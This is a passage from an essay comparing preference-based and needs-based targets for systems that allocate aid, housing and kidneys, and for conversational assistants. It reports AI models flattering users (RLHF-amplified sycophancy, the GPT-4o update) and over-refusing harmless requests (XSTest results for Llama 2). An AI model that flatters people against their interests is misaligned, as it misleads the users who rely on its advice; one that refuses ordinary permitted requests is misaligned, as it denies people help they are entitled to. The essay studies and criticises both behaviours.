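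To weigh poverty against gains, the researchers ranked households by

$$W(\hat y+\hat\Delta)-W(\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is predicted consumption without the money, $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted gain and $W$ is the social value of a given level of consumption. If $W$ is a straight line, only the gain matters. If it flattens as people get richer, a poor household can come first with a smaller gain. With the amounts of flattening that economists usually assume, the procedure selected at least as many of the households that would gain most as of the poorest. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

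A needs theorist has reason to hesitate before accepting this. Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains. The households that gained most had more working-age adults, while the poorest were more often headed by someone young or old. Ranking by gains would therefore move money from some elderly people to families with several workers. A larger rise in spending also isn't always a larger reduction in need, because consumption above the level that counts as enough doesn't reduce anyone's shortfall. On an index of food security, which is closer to a basic need, the poorest households gained more. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this largely to how the index works, since it reflects food per person and the poorest households are smaller. When they looked at total food consumption, the trade-off returned. The programme also served only poor people, so the study doesn't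 show that charities should prefer the comfortable to the destitute.

It may also be hard to predict who will benefit. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, analysed five randomized trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes and two medical treatments. In most of them, people who would have done worse without help gained somewhat more from it on average, but gains varied a great deal even among people with similar starting points. The job training trial showed no clear relationship between people's starting points and how much they gained.

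Sharma and Wilder then gave their model part of each person's outcome, information a real programme would lack. With that information, choosing people by expected benefit did much better than choosing the worst off. This usually held unless the policymaker valued gains to a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least four and a half times as much as gains to a person at the 25th. With only the information a real programme would have, choosing by expected benefit was clearly better in just one trial, the one on class sizes.

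The difficulty is partly that nobody can observe the same person with and without help. A hospital can check whether it correctly predicted which patients would be sickest, but it cannot observe how Y would have done without the place. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes a similar point, and adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put people at high risk first even where this does less good overall. Until an agency has good trial data, it also has a practical reason to rank by need, whether or not it accepts the moral ones. If it can run a trial, it has a reason to find out whether there are many people like Y.

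### Vulnerability scores for housing

Homelessness services in the United States have ranked people by need for years. In 2008, federal rules began to encourage housing providers to use risk assessments to prioritize the most vulnerable people, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). The most widely used tool was a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT).

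The assessment has 34 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and produces a score from 0 to 17. According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), the policy in Los Angeles recommended permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with continuing help, for people who scored 12 or more. Those who scored 8 to 11 could get either that or rapid re-housing, a more limited form of support, and those who scored 7 or less got rapid re-housing. These were only recommendations, so a person could qualify for housing without receiving any.

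The score is a sum of points, and an answer that indicates vulnerability typically adds one point, according to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023). A person gets a point for at least a year of continuous homelessness or for four or more episodes of it, so somebody homeless for ten years gets no more for that answer than somebody homeless for one. Adding up the points also treats different kinds of trouble as interchangeable, although needs theorists such as Doyal and Gough hold that one need can't substitute for another.

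In 2018, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania found that the tool did not effectively identify the clients at greatest risk of harm, and that its scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others. By the end of 2020, the tool's maintainers had announced that they would phase it out. Allegheny County replaced it with a tool of its own. Los Angeles has adopted a revised version and now uses the score to decide who is eligible rather than to rank people.

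The questions may be part of the problem. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reproduces some of them, including whether the person exchanges sex for money, runs drugs or shares needles. Answering yes can help someone get a flat, but they have to trust a stranger with the answer. People who have reason to fear the police or losing their children may say no, and their score will then understate their need. This could help explain the racial gap, but that is only a guess.

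The change in Los Angeles is a reasonable response to a weak measure. The difference between a 12 and a 13 is too unreliable to decide which of two people gets housing, but the score may still separate people in serious trouble from people who need only a deposit. The agency then needs another way to choose among those who qualify, such as waiting time, expected benefit or a lottery. Watkins and Human warn that whoever defines needs can determine who gets resources, and an agency that uses the score only for eligibility still has some of that power, though less than before.

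### Where preferences belong

A system can use need to decide who gets help and still let recipients choose the form it takes. The Kenyan households received cash and could spend it as they liked, on food, a roof or a share in a cousin's shop. The charity judged which families were poor and left each family to choose the satisfiers, meaning the things that would meet its needs.

The argument for cash is weaker when the giver cares about one particular need. In *Cash, Food, or Vouchers?* (2014), Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues compared the three forms of aid in a randomized trial in northern Ecuador. All three improved people's diets, but food raised calorie intake most and vouchers increased dietary variety most. A programme meant to prevent hunger might therefore choose food even if recipients would rather have money. In a clearer case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agency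 that brings clean water to a village has no good reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice.

Recipients should also be able to refuse an offer. Someone may turn down a supported flat because it is an hour from their friends. If refusing sends them to the back of the queue, the agency will learn little about what they need.

Preferences can also help set the allocation rule. In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses which swaps go ahead. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which facts about patients should affect priority. They then had people choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and turned the answers into weights for the algorithm.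 In simulations, how the weights ranked patients significantly affected who got a kidney, but their exact values mattered little.

This is a preference-based way to choose between X and Y. It has an advantage over leaving the choice to a programmer, because the people who pay for a health service, and may one day depend on it, have a better claim to set its priorities than a software company does. Something similar is possible in housing. Sharma and Wilder cite research that asked people whether limited housing should go to more vulnerable households or to those that would make better use of intensive help.

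But these are preferences about other people's lives, which many defenders of preferences would rather not count. A heavy drinker with failing kidneys needs a transplant as much as anyone else with failing kidneys. Some egalitarians think that people have a weaker claim to help when their own choices caused the need, while the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and others find this harsh. A survey can show which side is more popular, but not which is right. Majority support would not justify a hospital ranking patients by race, so something other than public preferences must limit which facts may count. Within those limits, public preferences can reasonably settle how much weight to give severity against benefit.

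### Why needs fit better here than in feeds

Needs are a better target for a system that allocates help than for a recommender, mainly because allocating help requires comparing people. The video app can satisfy one viewer's taste for comedies and another's for documentaries without deciding whose matters more. The clinic has to decide whom to help, and its applicants' preferences barely help it choose because they all want the same place. Their unmet needs at least differ in ways a doctor can examine.

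The charge of paternalism is also weaker here. A lock on the video app keeps the woman from something she wants, for her own good, whereas the clinic turns Z away so that it can offer the place to X or Y, who applied for it and can refuse it. Paternalism becomes a concern again when an agency dictates how people must use the help, and that is where their preferences deserve the most weight.

Needs also determine more of the decisions when a system allocates scarce help than when it ranks items in a feed. Most applicants to a housing programme, for example, are below any plausible minimum, so what they lack is directly relevant to every decision.

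Needs are not necessarily easier to measure here. The health algorithm and the housing questionnaire were both officially meant to rank people by need, and both ranked them badly. Mistakes are also more serious, because a patient with a low score may never learn that the programme exists, whereas a night worker can switch autoplay back on. A clinic that admits Y should therefore be able to tell X that it chose by expected benefit, and X should be able to dispute its estimate of how little the place would have helped X.

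## What each view implies for conversational assistants

Unlike a clinic's ranking software, a conversational assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can ask people what they want, tell them what they may have overlooked and respond to their objections. This should help with any alignment target. A preferentist can have the assistant check whether a person would still want what they asked for after thinking it over, and a needs theorist can have it ask about sleep or medicines. But developers also train the assistant on people's ratings of its answers, so if people like hearing that they are right, it can learn to tell them so.

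### How approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm what a user believes or has done, even when a better answer would disagree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training on human comparisons can increase it. If annotators slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model gives those answers slightly higher scores, and training then makes them more common. In an idealized version of this training, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

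$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is how hard the developers push for high scores.

Suppose the woman with the video app tells an assistant that she can drive safely on five hours of sleep. Before training, the assistant agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her the other 80%. Annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 60% of comparisons, so its score is higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. After training with $\lambda=1$, the assistant agrees 27% of the time. With $\lambda=5$ it agrees 65% of the time, and with $\lambda=10$, 94%. At these larger values, training turns the annotators' mild bias into a strong tendency to agree. If the annotators had chosen the correction 60% of the time instead, training with $\lambda=5$ would have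 cut agreement to 3%.

Shapira and his co-authors tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to each. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers made the results more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most prompts, but an assistant that learned to confirm a third of its users' mistakes would still be a bad adviser.

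Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. This requires knowing that the user is wrong, which is easier for a trivia question than for a quarrel with a sister. They also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person shares the misconception. They did not test this, but thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from users on answers to their own prompts.

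### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

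The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, but none of the tests the company used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The update reached users on April 24 and 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

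In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose from several default personalities. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even when user tests look good.

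A preferentist can say that the thumbs-up was just a bad proxy for users' preferences. People who enjoy a flattering answer may still not want a flatterer as an adviser, and some users complained as soon as they noticed the change. This is a good reply, and long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy. But OpenAI did not rely on satisfaction alone. It also adopted a rule that can block a launch however much users like the model, and such a rule limits how far their preferences are satisfied.

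### What agreeable answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily assistants side with their users. Across 11 models, the assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so the figures may not hold for current assistants.

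The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those with the agreeable assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and reported being 13% more likely to return to it.

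In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person a Reddit forum had blamed in a conflict. The effects were larger, and they were about the same whether the answer sounded warm or neutral and whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI.

The imagined conflicts are better evidence than the live conversations that flattery worsens people's judgment, because outsiders had already agreed who was at fault in them. In the live conversations, nobody knew who was at fault, and people who were in the right had less to apologize for. All three experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral assistant, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people contrite.

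*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a test that fits this suspicion. Its 1,099 participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with a sycophantic assistant than after one with a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results do not conflict. But they suggest that removing flattery may do little for people's judgment unless the assistant also tells them when they are wrong.

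### Loneliness and dependence

One conversation can't show whether people come to rely on an assistant. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants over 12 sessions. It had 1,364 American participants, including a control group that had no sessions. The researchers chose topics where the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

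| Outcome | Sycophantic assistant compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the assistant | Weaker by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale |
| How much better other people understood them than the assistant did | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
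| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |

Emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three kinds of assistant either. The sycophantic assistant seems to have made people find their friends and families slightly less satisfying by comparison, though it did not make them withdraw from others. The effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over several years.

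The people who picked the sycophantic assistant when offered all three tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A menu of personalities, like the one OpenAI promised, may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy. A preferentist could reply that feeling understood is a real benefit and that the harm in the trial was small. Many people might make the same choice if they knew about the harm.

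Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied loneliness more directly in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed better than text on both measures, but its advantage shrank with heavy use.

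People who used the chatbot more were also lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether people would have been less lonely without it. Luettgau and colleagues reported another discouraging result in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025).

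*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that relationships with assistants should preserve people's autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". These trials give developers reason to watch for both, but they don't identify an amount of use that causes serious harm, so they are too weak to support a floor such as a daily limit on chatbot use for adults.

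### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standards for how their assistants should behave. These are the kind of role standards Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors recommend, except that each company wrote its own instead of negotiating them with everyone affected.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version of the company's standard, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. This version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI considers faithfulness to human intent the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". That target lies somewhere between expressed intentions and informed preferences,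 since what matters to people can differ from what they type.

Harm minimization and honesty work mainly as constraints. Users direct the model's work, but only within boundaries set by OpenAI and each application's developers. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to what Doyal and Gough call autonomy. Care is the closest of the five values to wellbeing, which is not itself on the list. It includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms.

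Anthropic's standard for its assistant, Claude, is a constitution, which the company uses in training and calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude" in the current online edition of *Claude’s Constitution*. The original version, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), gives wellbeing a more prominent place. To be helpful, Claude should consider a user's immediate wishes, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. So wellbeing is part of the target, but Claude has to weigh it against what the user wants.

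Askell and colleagues reject both flattery and moralizing. They accept a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of informed preference. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks about it, they generally want Claude to lean towards that person's autonomy. Their absolute prohibitions concern catastrophes and grave crimes, such as helping to build biological weapons, rather than individual needs such as sleep or sobriety. The closest they come to a minimum protection for needs is a rule that Claude should direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it instructs otherwise.

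The two standards differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Both start from what a person wants on reflection, limit that by requiring honesty and avoiding severe harm, and leave most decisions about a person's own life to that person. Both also leave much to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new Spec is similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

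### An order for whisky

In March, a man asks his AI assistant, which has access to his shopping and bank accounts, to help him stay sober. In May, he tells it to order a bottle of whisky.

| View | He has only asked for help staying sober | He also set a rule: buy no alcohol until a day after he cancels the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Orders it, as he has on many Fridays | Orders it, unless the designers count setting the rule as a choice |
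| Informed preference | Asks about it, and orders if he would want it with a clear head | Waits a day |
| Needs floor | Orders it unless drinking would put him at risk of serious harm | The same, but treats the rule as evidence of risk |
| Role standard | Reminds him of his request in March, then usually does as he decides | Holds him to the rule for a day |

A system that considers only purchases will order the whisky. Russell's broader definition of behaviour includes the request in March, so an assistant built on his principles would have conflicting evidence about what the man wants.

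As with the app and the next film, the assistant can do better by asking, but here a mistake costs far more. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the bottle is for a dinner guest, which would make ordering it worth +1, and a 30% chance that he would drink it himself and regret it, which would make ordering it worth −5. Ordering without asking is worth $0.7-1.5=-0.8$, and refusing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, and orders only when he says the bottle is for a guest, the result is worth

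$$0.7-1.5q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that he hides the fact that it is for him. Asking is better than refusing as long as $q$ is below about 0.47.

The case is harder if he says the whisky is for him and he has changed his mind about drinking. He may have thought it over for weeks, or he may have had a terrible day. The assistant could suggest that he decide in the morning, but if he insists, his informed preference is still uncertain, and somebody has to decide whether to go by what he said before or what he says now.

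Under a needs floor, the right response depends on his health. One bottle is unlikely to do serious harm to a man who gave up drinking to lose weight, but it could be disastrous for someone recovering from alcoholism. Even then, refusing is not always safe. People who are physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so if he has relapsed and is drinking heavily, he needs a doctor more than he needs his orders blocked. He could also walk to a shop. If an informed adult may waive the floor, as seemed best in the sleep case, the assistant would place the order once he had made a considered decision.

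The assistant's role matters too. A supermarket's shopping agent has much less reason to bring up his sobriety than an assistant he asked to help him stay sober. Neither should deceive him for his own good by pretending that the whisky is out of stock, even though that would probably keep him sober for the evening.

What the assistant may do depends most on his earlier instruction. "Help me stay sober" clearly authorizes a reminder, but probably not a refusal to spend his own money. The rule about cancelling a day ahead does authorize a refusal, so an assistant that follows it is holding him to his own limit and needs no theory of what is good for him. Most software follows the latest instruction, which would defeat the purpose of such a rule, so developers have to let people mark an instruction as one that still applies after they change their minds.

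The published standards point towards asking the user first. The new Model Spec includes a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions, according to Newsroom America, so his request in March should count. Anthropic favours autonomy in legal activities that endanger only the person asking, which suggests Claude should usually mention his earlier request and let him decide, unless he seems to be in danger.

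### Assistants that refuse or lecture

An assistant that refused because of one remark in March would often fail the man. He might be cooking with the whisky or buying his father a present, and he would have to justify an ordinary purchase to a machine. People who want AI to serve preferences can argue that any system that tries to look after its users is likely to fail them in this way.

Common measures of safety make these failures easy to miss. Laukkonen and colleagues report that language models' refusal rate for harmful requests has risen from almost zero in early models to more than 97%, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused more than a third of them. That model is old, and the result is evidence of crude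 safety training rather than of an attempt to improve anyone's wellbeing, but it shows how badly a system can misjudge when caution is needed.

Lecturing also has drawbacks. In the three-week trial, participants found the challenging assistant less helpful than the sycophantic one, were less inclined to act on its advice, and ended up no happier. Good advice does little for people who ignore it, so when an assistant corrects someone, it has to do so in a way they will listen to.

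These findings count against using refusals and lectures to promote wellbeing, but they don't show that wellbeing is the wrong target. An assistant that aims at someone's wellbeing has a reason not to lecture them if the lecture would leave them worse off. But if developers regularly misjudge what is good for people, an assistant that aims at people's considered preferences may leave them better off than one that aims directly at their wellbeing. This risk is considerable because a company is likely to hear about the man whose assistant helped him relapse, but unlikely to hear about the thousands who could not buy a present.

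Unneeded refusals can also deprive the assistant of information. If the man learns that the assistant blocks his orders when he mentions his sobriety, he may stop mentioning it. The assistant would then have no reason to ask about the whisky on a night when a question might have helped.
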